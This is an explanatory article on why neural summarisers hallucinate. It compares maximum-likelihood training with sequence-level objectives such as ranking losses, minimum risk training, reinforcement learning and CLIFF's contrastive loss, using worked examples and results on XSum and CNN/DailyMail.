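# Training summarisers on whole summaries to reduce hallucination, compared with maximum-likelihood training

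## Unfaithful summaries and the standard way of training a summariser

Automatic summarisation programs shorten a text while keeping its main content. Extractive programs copy sentences or passages from the source. Abstractive programs write new sentences, and since the mid-2010s most of them have been neural networks that generate a summary one word at a time. Because abstractive programs write their own sentences, they can produce a fluent summary that states something the source does not support, which researchers call hallucination.

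Researchers have partly blamed hallucination on how these networks are trained. The standard method, maximum likelihood, teaches a network to predict each next word of a summary that a person wrote, and never shows it a wrong summary. From about 2018, researchers began to train against hallucination by scoring or comparing whole summaries. The question is how much hallucination this removes and what drawbacks it has.

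### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of error

Take a short news item, invented for the purpose:

> Fire broke out at a furniture warehouse in Leeds early on Tuesday. Crews from Bradford helped to fight the blaze, which destroyed the building. The night watchman escaped unhurt.

Summary A, "A fire has destroyed a furniture warehouse in Leeds", is faithful because the document supports everything in it. It leaves out the watchman, but an omission does not make a summary unfaithful.

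Summary B, "A fire has destroyed a furniture warehouse in Bradford", contains an intrinsic error, which means it misstates information from the document. "An electrical fire has destroyed a furniture warehouse in Leeds" contains an extrinsic error because it adds a cause for the fire, which the document doesn't give.

A summary is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. If investigators later traced the fire to faulty wiring, the "electrical" summary would be factual but still unfaithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a BBC article reporting that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. The journalist's own summary and one model's summary both dated the election to 2016, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article. Maynez and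 colleagues would accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), most researchers are warier because nobody can verify the additions from the source.

Papers define these terms slightly differently. Maynez and colleagues sort errors by where the material came from, whereas Ji and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for statements that the source contradicts. For example, one model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when summarising the Goldsmith article, which mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not say that he had held the office. This error is intrinsic on the first definition and arguably extrinsic on the second. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, do not count an unsupported statement as an error if Wikipedia confirms it. Error rates from different papers therefore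 do not always measure the same thing. Many papers also use "factual consistency" to mean faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is right.

### Two news datasets

Most of the experiments use one or both of two collections of news articles. Each article is paired with a reference summary, which is treated as the correct answer during training.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. They used each article's one-sentence introduction, usually written by the journalist who wrote the piece, as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. This took little effort and gave well-written summaries, but the introduction often contains a first name, date or place that the rest of the article does not repeat, which makes the reference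 summary unfaithful to its source.

The CNN/DailyMail dataset began as a test of reading comprehension. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) collected articles from the two news sites, along with the bullet points that the sites printed beside them, and turned the bullet points into fill-in-the-blank questions. Later researchers joined the bullet points into summaries of three or four sentences. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a version with 287,226 article-summary pairs for training.

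The two collections differ most in how far the reference summaries depart from the wording of the articles, as figures from Narayan and colleagues show:

| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Summary word pairs absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |

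A model trained on CNN/DailyMail learns to stay close to its source's wording, which is a fairly safe way to be faithful. Human judges in *FEQA* (2020) rated the near-copies from such models as significantly more faithful than the freer summaries from models trained on XSum. XSum has therefore become the usual dataset for work on hallucination, and *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) still uses it, deriving a Hindi dataset from it. The finding also suggests that a training method can raise faithfulness on XSum simply by raising extractiveness, the degree to which a summary copies wording from its source.

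### What the measures compute

ROUGE, the oldest of the common measures, counts the words a summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Papers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of the summary's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the summary.

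ROUGE scores are calculated without the source document. With summary A as the reference, summary B gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.89 because it shares eight of its nine words with A. A third summary, C, "Blaze wrecks Leeds furniture warehouse", is faithful but scores 0.43 because it shares only three words with A.

The other measures compare a summary with its source:

- FactCC is a classifier that labels a summary sentence consistent or inconsistent with the document. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained it on errors that they made by rule, taking sentences from news articles and swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or inserting a "not".
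- QuestEval works through questions and answers. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, generate questions from the summary and check whether the document yields the same answers (precision). They also generate questions from the document, weight them by importance and check whether the summary can answer them (recall). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it can rise because a summary covers more as well as because it errs less.
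- An entailment score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the summary follows from the document. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, count a summary as entailed when that probability passes 0.5.
- AlignScore cuts the document into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. As Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe it, a trained model scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages these. A summary with one sentence at 0.9 and another at 0.1 comes out at 0.5.

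All four of these are themselves imperfect models, and how far to trust them is a question of its own.

### Maximum likelihood, teacher forcing and beam search

A summariser reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a document *x* and the tokens written so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since this product is tiny, researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. This sum is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the summary.

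Maximum-likelihood training makes the reference summary likelier. If the reference consists of the tokens y*₁ to y*ₙ, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$L_{\text{ML}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

added up over all the documents in the training set. The same procedure also goes by the names of cross-entropy training and, when it starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, supervised fine-tuning.

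Each term in the sum is conditioned on the earlier tokens of the reference summary, rather than on the tokens the model would have generated. This is called teacher forcing, and it makes training fast and stable. When the model is used, however, it must continue from its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

A trained model usually chooses among the enormous number of possible summaries by beam search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial summaries, which was four in the work of See and colleagues. It extends each by one token, trying the likely candidates, then keeps the most probable results and repeats until the summaries are complete. It then returns the finished summary with the highest log-probability, often after adjusting for length.

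Suppose that at some point in training the model assigns warehouse summary A, the reference, a log-probability of -6.0 and summary B one of -5.5, which makes B about 1.65 times as likely as A. These numbers are invented, like the news item. The summaries differ only in their last word, the place name. If the shared words contribute -5.0 to each total, "Leeds" contributes -1.0 (a probability of 0.37) and "Bradford" contributes -0.5 (0.61).

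The loss on this example is 6.0, calculated only from the log-probabilities of the tokens in A. Suppose training improves the model's prediction of the opening words, raising the log-probability of the shared part from -5.0 to -4.4. The loss falls to 5.4, but B is still likelier than A, at -4.9 against -5.4, because both have gained the same amount. A beam search that has kept both will return B, which has the wrong city, and a wider search will not help because the model scores B higher. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) describe a related problem in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, where the output of beam search often gets worse as the beam gets wider.

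The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising the probability of "Leeds" lowers that of the alternatives, including "Bradford". With enough passes over this one article, A would overtake B. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *BRIO* that a model with zero loss would give no probability to anything except the reference. But training lowers the probability of each alternative according to how likely it currently is, regardless of how wrong it is. The faithful summary C, which starts with "Blaze" where the reference has the word "A", loses probability in the same way as an error.

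A summariser also has to work on articles that have no reference summary. Whether it gives the right city a higher probability than a wrong one then depends on how it generalises from training, which included no "direct supervision to compare" one plausible summary with another, as Zhao and colleagues put it. Most datasets have only one reference per document, so training also lacks the indirect evidence that several good summaries would provide.

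Label smoothing, a common refinement, does not change this much. It takes a small share of the target probability from the reference token and spreads it equally over all the other tokens in the vocabulary. "Bradford" then appears in the loss, but with the same target probability as "banana".

### Objectives that score whole summaries

A sequence-level objective computes its loss from entire summaries. It therefore needs summaries other than the reference, either deliberately damaged copies of it or candidates that a model has generated. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) stress that generating and scoring several candidates for every training document takes a lot of computation. There are too many possible summaries to enumerate, so training uses a handful. Most methods also keep the maximum-likelihood loss as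 a second term, or otherwise keep the model close to its starting point, so that it does not lose its ability to write. The methods differ in how they use these summaries.

One approach separates the two summaries inside the network. While it processes a summary, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, and averaging these lists gives a representation of the whole. Cao and Wang train the model so that representations of correct summaries lie close together and those of incorrect ones lie further off. This takes at least two correct summaries, so they translate the reference into German and back to get a paraphrase, A′. For A, the loss is

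$$-\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(A,A')}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(A,A')} + e^{\,\text{sim}(A,B)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two representations. If A is equally similar to A′ and to B, say 0.9 in both cases, the loss is 0.69. If the similarity to B drops to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. B now has a term of its own, but the term contains its representation and not its probability. The model computes its token probabilities from the same internal states, so one can expect B to become less likely, though the formula does not require it.

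Ranking losses act on the probabilities directly. The simplest version in Zhao and colleagues takes a better and a worse summary and demands that the better one lead by a margin β:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \beta - \log p(A \mid x) + \log p(B \mid x)\bigr)$$

With β set to 1, the warehouse example gives a loss of 1 + 6.0 - 5.5 = 1.5. Improving the eight shared words doesn't change this loss, because it raises both summaries' scores equally. The loss reaches zero only when A scores at least one point higher than B, which requires changing the relative probabilities of "Leeds" and "Bradford". Liu and colleagues extend the idea to a longer list of candidates, with a larger margin for those further apart in rank. Preference optimisation, which trains large language models on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, belongs to the same family of methods.

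The remaining approach gives each summary a reward and trains the model to raise its expected, or average, reward. Suppose an entailment classifier gives A 0.9 and B 0.2. If A and B are the only candidates, their probabilities rescale to 0.38 and 0.62, and the expected reward is 0.46. Swapping the two probabilities would raise it to 0.64, so training shifts probability towards A. Edunov and colleagues compute the expected reward over a small set of candidates. Reinforcement learning estimates it from samples. The model writes a summary, receives a reward and makes that summary more or less likely depending on the reward. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compares the sampled summary with one written by taking the most likely token at every step, and reinforces the sample only if it gets a higher reward.

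Ranking and reward methods both need a measure of which summary is better, and neither method inherently favours faithful summaries. Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE as the reward, and Liu and colleagues used it to rank candidates. ROUGE scores A above B, but it also scores B, at 0.89, far above the faithful summary C, at 0.43. A model trained on that second comparison would learn to prefer the summary with the wrong city.

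## Up to 2020: why maximum-likelihood training was blamed

In an early count cited by Ji and colleagues, Falke and colleagues found hallucinations in 25% of the summaries from three systems. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues found far more on XSum. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set and took five summaries of each: the reference summary and one from each of four systems trained on XSum by maximum likelihood. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article, marked any words the article did not support, and labelled them as intrinsic or extrinsic errors. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators gave at least one word the same label.

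| Source of the summaries | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words (See and colleagues) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network (Narayan and colleagues) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer, trained from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer, pretrained on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Reference summaries | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

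The reference summaries, which training treats as correct, were no more faithful than the systems' summaries. More than three-quarters of the references contained something the article did not support.

Few of the systems' additions were useful background knowledge. The annotators also checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google. Even for the pretrained Transformer, the best of the four systems, they agreed that only about one hallucinated summary in nine was true. Maynez and colleagues did not check the reference summaries this way, and presumed that the journalists' facts were correct.

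### Three explanations and what each predicts

The most obvious possible cause of hallucination is the reference summaries. A model trained to imitate summaries with many unsupported details will add such details itself. If that is the cause, cleaner data should reduce hallucination, and so should a loss that leaves out bad references. A new objective that still relies on every reference being correct should do little.

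Exposure bias is another possible cause of hallucination, since one wrong word from the model could lead to more. Training the model on its own output should reduce this problem, but cleaning the references would not.

Models may also hallucinate because their training includes no bad summaries. If so, they would still hallucinate even with perfect references, and the remedy would be an objective that shows the model bad summaries or compares better summaries with worse ones.

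### Noisy references

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for generating headlines from news text. They found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. In one headline, Microsoft releases a software upgrade on "Thursday", a day the text never mentions.

Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving such headlines a very low probability. The loss on a reference grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so a few references to which the model gives almost no probability can outweigh many that it predicts well. To keep the loss down, the model has to give "Thursday" a fair probability with nothing in the text to justify it, and it will then put made-up days into other headlines. Kang and Hashimoto compare this to fitting a single bell curve to a large cluster of points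 and a small stray one. The curve that minimises this loss is centred between the two clusters, where there is hardly any data.

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tracked this imitation as it developed during training. They saved copies of two pretrained summarisers, BART and PEGASUS, at ten points during training, had each copy summarise 800 articles, and used a classifier to judge whether the summaries contained errors. On XSum, errors gradually became more common, although the researchers had expected them to become rarer. Over the same period, BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 a tenth of the way through training to 44.7 at the end. The first saved copy of BART already copied from the articles about as much as the references did, so increasingly free wording doesn't explain the rise in errors. In one example, the model soon learned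 to predict a word that the article supported and only later learned one that the reference had added.

*FactPEGASUS* (2022) describes fine-tuned models that reproduce the kinds of hallucination in their dataset and forget more faithful behaviour from pretraining. Large language models can also learn to hallucinate from fine-tuning. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries by clinicians nearly doubled its hallucinations, to 57, and unsupported medical procedures rose from 2 to 11. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on financial text supply revenue figures and growth rates when the source has none, apparently because financial summaries usually contain them.

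Imitation of the references explains extrinsic errors much better than intrinsic ones. In the XSum study, the four systems made intrinsic errors in 17% to 20% of their summaries, compared with 7.4% of the references, so most of these errors must have another cause. The choice of model also matters, since the pretrained Transformer was the most faithful of the four, although all of them learned from the same references.

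### Filtering, loss truncation and control codes

If the references are at fault, one can remove the bad ones before training. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, discarded every training pair whose reference contained a name, number or date missing from the source. This cut XSum's training set from 204,045 pairs to 110,745. The rule also misses any error that does not involve a name, number or date.

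Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, which uses the model's losses to identify bad references. Training begins with ordinary maximum likelihood on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to quality and the model can learn grammar even from a bad reference. The program then estimates a cut-off from the losses on the most recent 10,000 examples. When an example's loss exceeds the cut-off, the program sets that loss to zero, so the model learns nothing from the example. The method works because bad references tend to have higher losses. Among the Gigaword headlines, those with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest.

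Kang and Hashimoto dropped the 60% of training examples with the highest loss, which must have included many sound ones. They also changed how the model produced headlines, sampling many and choosing at random from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers rated these headlines 3.79 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for those from a likelihood-trained model with beam search and 3.63 for human-written ones. No likelihood-trained model used the same selection step, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from dropping examples.

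Flores and Cohan's retest was less encouraging. They counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a name, number or date that the source lacked. Truncation lowered the rate of hallucinated summaries from 76.9% to 72.6% on XSum and from 68.1% to 58.8% on CNN/DailyMail. The 76.9% matches the figure for XSum's references only by coincidence. After one pass through the XSum data, the average loss was 0.049 on noisy references and 0.043 on clean ones, and the losses overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate the two groups. Their model had already been trained on XSum before the experiment, which may have narrowed the gap.

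Goyal and colleagues truncate the loss on individual tokens, so the model can still learn from the rest of a reference that contains one invented detail. They report substantially fewer errors on XSum, with summaries about as abstractive as before.

Control codes mark how noisy each training example is, so no data has to be discarded. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) first gives every reference a hallucination score, using one of two methods. The simpler score is the share of the reference's words that do not occur in the source. This penalises paraphrase, so the other method compares two models, one that sees the source and one that sees only the reference text so far. A token counts as a hallucination if the model with the source predicts a different token and gives the actual one a lower probability than the other model does. For example, if the source for a biography gives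 the person's profession but not their nationality, "French" would probably count, because the model with the source would predict "writer".

Filippova sorts the scores into five bands and starts each source with a tag for its band. During training, the model learns what kind of text goes with each tag. When it generates text after training, it always gets the tag for the cleanest band. She tested the method on WikiBio, where the task is to write a sentence about a person from a table of facts. With the two-model score, raters found 66% of the sentences faithful, up from 51%, and the sentences covered as many facts as before. Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data, by the word-overlap score, made the output more precise but left out more of the table.

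Filtering, truncation and control codes all keep the maximum-likelihood loss and change what it applies to. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) tries the reverse and changes the objective but keeps the noisy references. Contrastive training still left hallucinations because those references served as its good examples, so the paper adds a control code to remedy this.

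### Exposure bias and minimum risk training

The clearest early test of a sequence-level objective against hallucination comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, compared maximum likelihood with minimum risk training, which lowers the expected loss over a set of the model's own outputs:

$$\sum_{y \in S(x)} \tilde{P}(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y, y^*), \qquad \tilde{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

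Here *S(x)* is a sample of candidate translations, four in this experiment, and Δ measures how far a candidate falls short of the reference translation *y\**. The second formula rescales the candidates' probabilities, as in the warehouse example, and α controls how strongly the most likely candidate dominates. Wang and Sennrich set Δ to one minus BLEU, a measure of word overlap similar to ROUGE.

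The German-to-English models were trained on medical texts, then tested on medical texts and four other kinds of text (IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles). Two native German speakers judged the output. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the original. For "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), the likelihood-trained model produced "Do not pass it", while the model with minimum risk training produced "We have found it".

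On the unfamiliar kinds of text, minimum risk training cut the hallucination rate from 35% to 29%. With a better starting model, trained with label smoothing, the rate fell from 33% to 26%. Each figure comes from 500 translations, and both reductions are statistically significant. On medical texts, the likelihood-trained models hallucinated in only 1% to 2% of cases, and minimum risk training did not consistently improve BLEU.

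To find out why, Wang and Sennrich gave the models unrelated sentences to score as if they were translations. After the first few words, the likelihood-trained model found the words of an unrelated sentence about as probable as those of the correct translation, so it was unlikely to recover from a bad opening. Minimum risk training widened the gap between these probabilities at later positions. This weakness also helps explain why wider beams do harm, since a wider search is more likely to keep a bad opening. Widening the beam from 4 to 50 raised hallucinations from 33% to 39% in the likelihood-trained model with label smoothing, and from 26% to 32% after minimum risk training.

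The results from minimum risk training are good evidence that a sequence-level objective can reduce hallucination, but weaker evidence that exposure bias caused it. Minimum risk training exposes the model to its own output during training, but it also trains the model to favour the better of several outputs. The results would look much the same if most of the reduction came from comparing outputs.

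It is also unclear how far the finding applies to summarisation. A translation unrelated to its source is a much cruder failure than a summary with a wrong date. And exposure bias did most harm on unfamiliar text, whereas the XSum systems hallucinated in over 70% of their summaries of articles similar to their training data.

Treating exposure bias doesn't require a new objective either. Paulus and colleagues still used the maximum-likelihood loss but, a quarter of the time, fed their summariser its own previous word instead of the reference's. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes an even simpler approach, which replaces a tenth of the tokens with random ones.

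### Training without bad examples

The strongest theoretical case against the likelihood objective came later. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a language model can be bound to make errors even if its training data contain none. They turn the model into a classifier that calls an output valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then test this classifier on an equal mix of valid outputs and random errors. If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is how often the classifier is wrong, then

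$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous outputs. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model gives to outputs above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that they make up. A model that cannot tell valid from invalid at all gets about half the classifier's cases wrong, which pushes the bound towards 100%.

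The model could avoid this with a large δ, but maximum-likelihood training tends to push δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, contains a special case of the result. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

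The proof holds for any model fitted to a distribution of text, whether or not it writes one word at a time, so hallucination can occur without noisy data or exposure bias. But the birthday result concerns facts that a model has to remember, and a summariser is given its source. If the model can use the source to tell correct statements from incorrect ones, err_iiv is small and the bound is almost uninformative. The result applies most naturally to details that can't be checked against the article, like the dates and first names that XSum's references add. It does not show that maximum-likelihood training must lead a summariser to say that the Leeds fire was in Bradford.

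OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), attributes the problem to a lack of negative examples, since a model sees only fluent text in pretraining, with nothing marked as false. It adds that some errors would remain even if false statements were labelled. Recent surveys have not settled on one cause. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists both teacher forcing and the shortage of negative examples, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) concludes that data, training and the way a model generates text usually contribute together.

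One way to supply the missing examples is unlikelihood training. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed it to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their likelihood-trained model continued a passage by always choosing the likeliest word, 43% of its word sequences were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They concluded that "the likelihood objective itself is at fault" and added a second term to the loss at each position *t*:

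$$-\log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \,\in\, C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid y^*_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first term is ordinary maximum likelihood. *C_t* is a set of tokens the model should avoid at that position, and α is the penalty's weight. If "Bradford" were in the set for the last word of the warehouse summary, its probability of 0.61 would add a penalty of 0.94 with α at 1. Lowering that probability to 0.10 would reduce the penalty to 0.11. The penalty applies to "Bradford" but not to a harmless alternative such as "Blaze", a distinction that maximum likelihood alone does not make.

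In unlikelihood training, Welleck and colleagues penalised words that had already appeared. In a sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises any phrase in it that repeats an earlier one. A simple program can find repetitions, but it can't tell that a summary names the wrong city. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applied the method to contradictions in dialogue, which required datasets with labelled examples. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) also relies on labels for the hallucinated passages in summaries.

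Reinforcement learning can do without labels if a program can score the output. Paulus and colleagues, with ROUGE-L as the reward *r*, minimised

$$\bigl(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\bigr) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

where *yˢ* is the sampled summary and *ŷ* the one made up of the likeliest tokens.

On CNN/DailyMail, this raised ROUGE-1 from 38.30 to 41.16 but made the summaries harder to read. Five raters scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability, and the average fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary of a motor-racing report contained the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, against 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same report. Adding the maximum-likelihood loss back in raised average readability to 7.04 and lowered ROUGE-1 to 39.87, both still higher than with maximum-likelihood training alone.

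Paulus and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and their own example is a reason to doubt that the combined training ensured it. The summary from that training calls Jenson Button someone's "team mate in the 11 races", but the article is describing Nico Rosberg and Lewis Hamilton. In the XSum study, ROUGE correlated at only 0.16 to 0.20 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, while an entailment score reached 0.43.

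Maynez and colleagues tried using the entailment score to choose between finished summaries. For each article, they took whichever of the four systems' summaries the classifier rated most likely to follow from the source. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.42 to 35.93. They suggested using entailment in training too, but warned that a model could score well just by copying an article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

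## 2021: contrasting reference summaries with constructed errors

To train a model against unfaithful summaries, researchers need examples of them. Collecting these by hand is slow, but a program can produce them by adding errors to reference summaries or by selecting low-confidence model output. Several groups tried this in 2021. The best-studied method is CLIFF, by Cao and Wang, which later papers often use for comparison.

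### How CLIFF's loss works

CLIFF fine-tunes BART or PEGASUS on the equally weighted sum of the usual maximum-likelihood loss and a contrastive loss, which compares representations of whole summaries by cosine similarity. To represent a summary, CLIFF averages the outputs of the last layer of the decoder, the part of the network that generates the summary, and passes the average through a small extra network.

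The earlier formula for the warehouse summaries had a single negative example. With a set *N* of them, the loss for a correct summary A and its paraphrase A′ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(A,A')/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(A,A')/\tau} + \sum_{B \in N} e^{\,\text{sim}(A,B)/\tau}}$$

where τ, the temperature, is 1 in CLIFF. The full loss adds the same term with A and A′ exchanged. During training, each XSum article comes with five negative examples and each CNN/DailyMail article with four, drawn at random from a larger stock.

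Suppose three negative examples each have a similarity of 0.8 to A, while A′ has a similarity of 0.9. The top of the fraction is e^0.9, or 2.46, and the three negative examples add 6.68 to the bottom, so the fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training pushes the three similarities down to 0, the loss falls to 0.80.

At a temperature of 1, this loss is not very sensitive to the gap between correct and incorrect summaries. It would be 1.39 with no gap, and a gap of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.08. At the temperature of 0.05 that *FactPEGASUS* uses, the same gap would lower it to 0.34.

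Cao and Wang describe the loss as raising the probability of correct summaries and lowering that of incorrect ones, but it affects probabilities only indirectly. Warehouse summaries A and B share their first eight words, and the decoder predicts the ninth from numbers it computes before reading that word. Those numbers are therefore identical for A and B, so the contrastive loss can only separate what the decoder computes after reading "Leeds" or "Bradford". The loss changes the choice between the two names only because the network uses the same weights throughout. It could fall a long way while B, at -5.5, stayed likelier than A, at -6.0.

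### Which summaries count as correct

Cao and Wang discarded any paraphrase that introduced a new name or altered a quotation. This left 182,114 paraphrases for XSum's 204,045 training articles, but only 91,468 for CNN/DailyMail's 287,227. As the formula is written, an article with only one correct summary adds nothing to the contrastive loss, so if training followed it, about two-thirds of the CNN/DailyMail articles did not contribute to that loss.

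Many XSum references themselves contain errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, re-examined the 500 references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. They found extrinsic errors in names in 35.9% of them and in numbers or quantities in 18.2%. CLIFF treats such references as correct. If a reference gives a first name that the article lacks, the contrastive loss may train the model to distinguish it from a copy with a different unsupported name, which doesn't teach the model to check the article.

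### Which errors to imitate

Cao and Wang first studied the errors that existing models make. Two annotators marked errors in 600 summaries generated by likelihood-trained versions of BART and PEGASUS, using 150 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error. Intrinsic errors were rarer, and more than 55% of them involved a name. The annotators agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

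The annotations also showed that the model usually gave the first token of a name or number a lower probability when it belonged to an extrinsic error than when it was correct. For example, BART summarised an article about a testimonial match for the footballer Wayne Rooney and wrongly named the opponents as Manchester City, giving the first token of that name a probability of 0.10. The article did not contain "Wayne" either, but BART gave this correct first name a probability of 0.92.

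A likely reason is that when the article doesn't name the opponents, no club stands out, so BART has to pick from many about equally plausible names, each with a low probability. Only the first token of an invented name has this low probability. Once BART has written "Manchester", there are few ways to continue, so the remaining tokens get high probabilities.

### Four ways to make a wrong summary

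CLIFF uses four procedures to create negative examples. Cao and Wang illustrate the procedures with a reference summary about a short-eared owl that was found emaciated in Flintshire and is now recovering.

| Procedure | How it works | What happens to the owl |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replaces a name in the reference with another of the same type from the article | "Flintshire" becomes "Bettisfield" |
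| Mask-and-fill | Blanks out a name and has BART fill the gap without seeing the article | It turns up "in a field in South Yorkshire" |
| Regeneration | Gives a summariser the article and the reference up to a name, and has it write the rest | It turns up in Nottinghamshire and goes to a wildlife centre |
| Low-confidence output | Keeps a model's own summary if a name or number in it started with a low probability | It becomes an "injured golden owl" from a coal mine in Lancashire |

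Entity swaps need no trained model, but they produce only intrinsic errors because every replacement comes from the article. Mask-and-fill produces extrinsic errors, since Cao and Wang kept only summaries with a name absent from both the article and the reference. But BART fills the masks without seeing the article, so it can drift off the subject. In a variant that blanks out related phrases as well as names, the owl is "dead" in London yet "now recuperating well", a contradiction that a summariser can reject without learning to check facts. Regeneration stays closer to the article, but its output still starts with the wording of the reference.

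Low-confidence summaries contain errors that a real model generated. To collect them, Cao and Wang had a likelihood-trained BART summarise the training articles and took the final beam-search candidates. A candidate became a negative example if the first token of any name or number had a probability below 0.21. They chose that cut-off because it best matched the annotated errors. The match was fairly good on XSum, with an F1 score of 74, but the score on CNN/DailyMail was only 40. The low score means that the rule missed many errors, flagged many sound summaries, or both. When a sound summary is flagged, training pushes the model away from it.

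### Results on the automatic measures

Using low-confidence summaries as negative examples gave the best results on XSum. The table compares BART trained with ordinary maximum likelihood and BART trained with CLIFF using those examples. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| | XSum, maximum likelihood | XSum, CLIFF | CNN/DailyMail, maximum likelihood | CNN/DailyMail, CLIFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 33.09 | 33.35 | 50.94 | 51.05 |
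| FactCC | 23.92 | 25.47 | 49.07 | 50.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.14 | 36.19 | 40.82 | 41.01 |

The rise in both faithfulness scores on XSum was statistically significant, but QuestEval, the paper's main measure, rose by only a quarter of a point. ROUGE-L fell by almost a point. Some of that fall could be harmless, because a model that stops inventing details will match fewer of the invented details in the references. The improvements on CNN/DailyMail were smaller and not significant.

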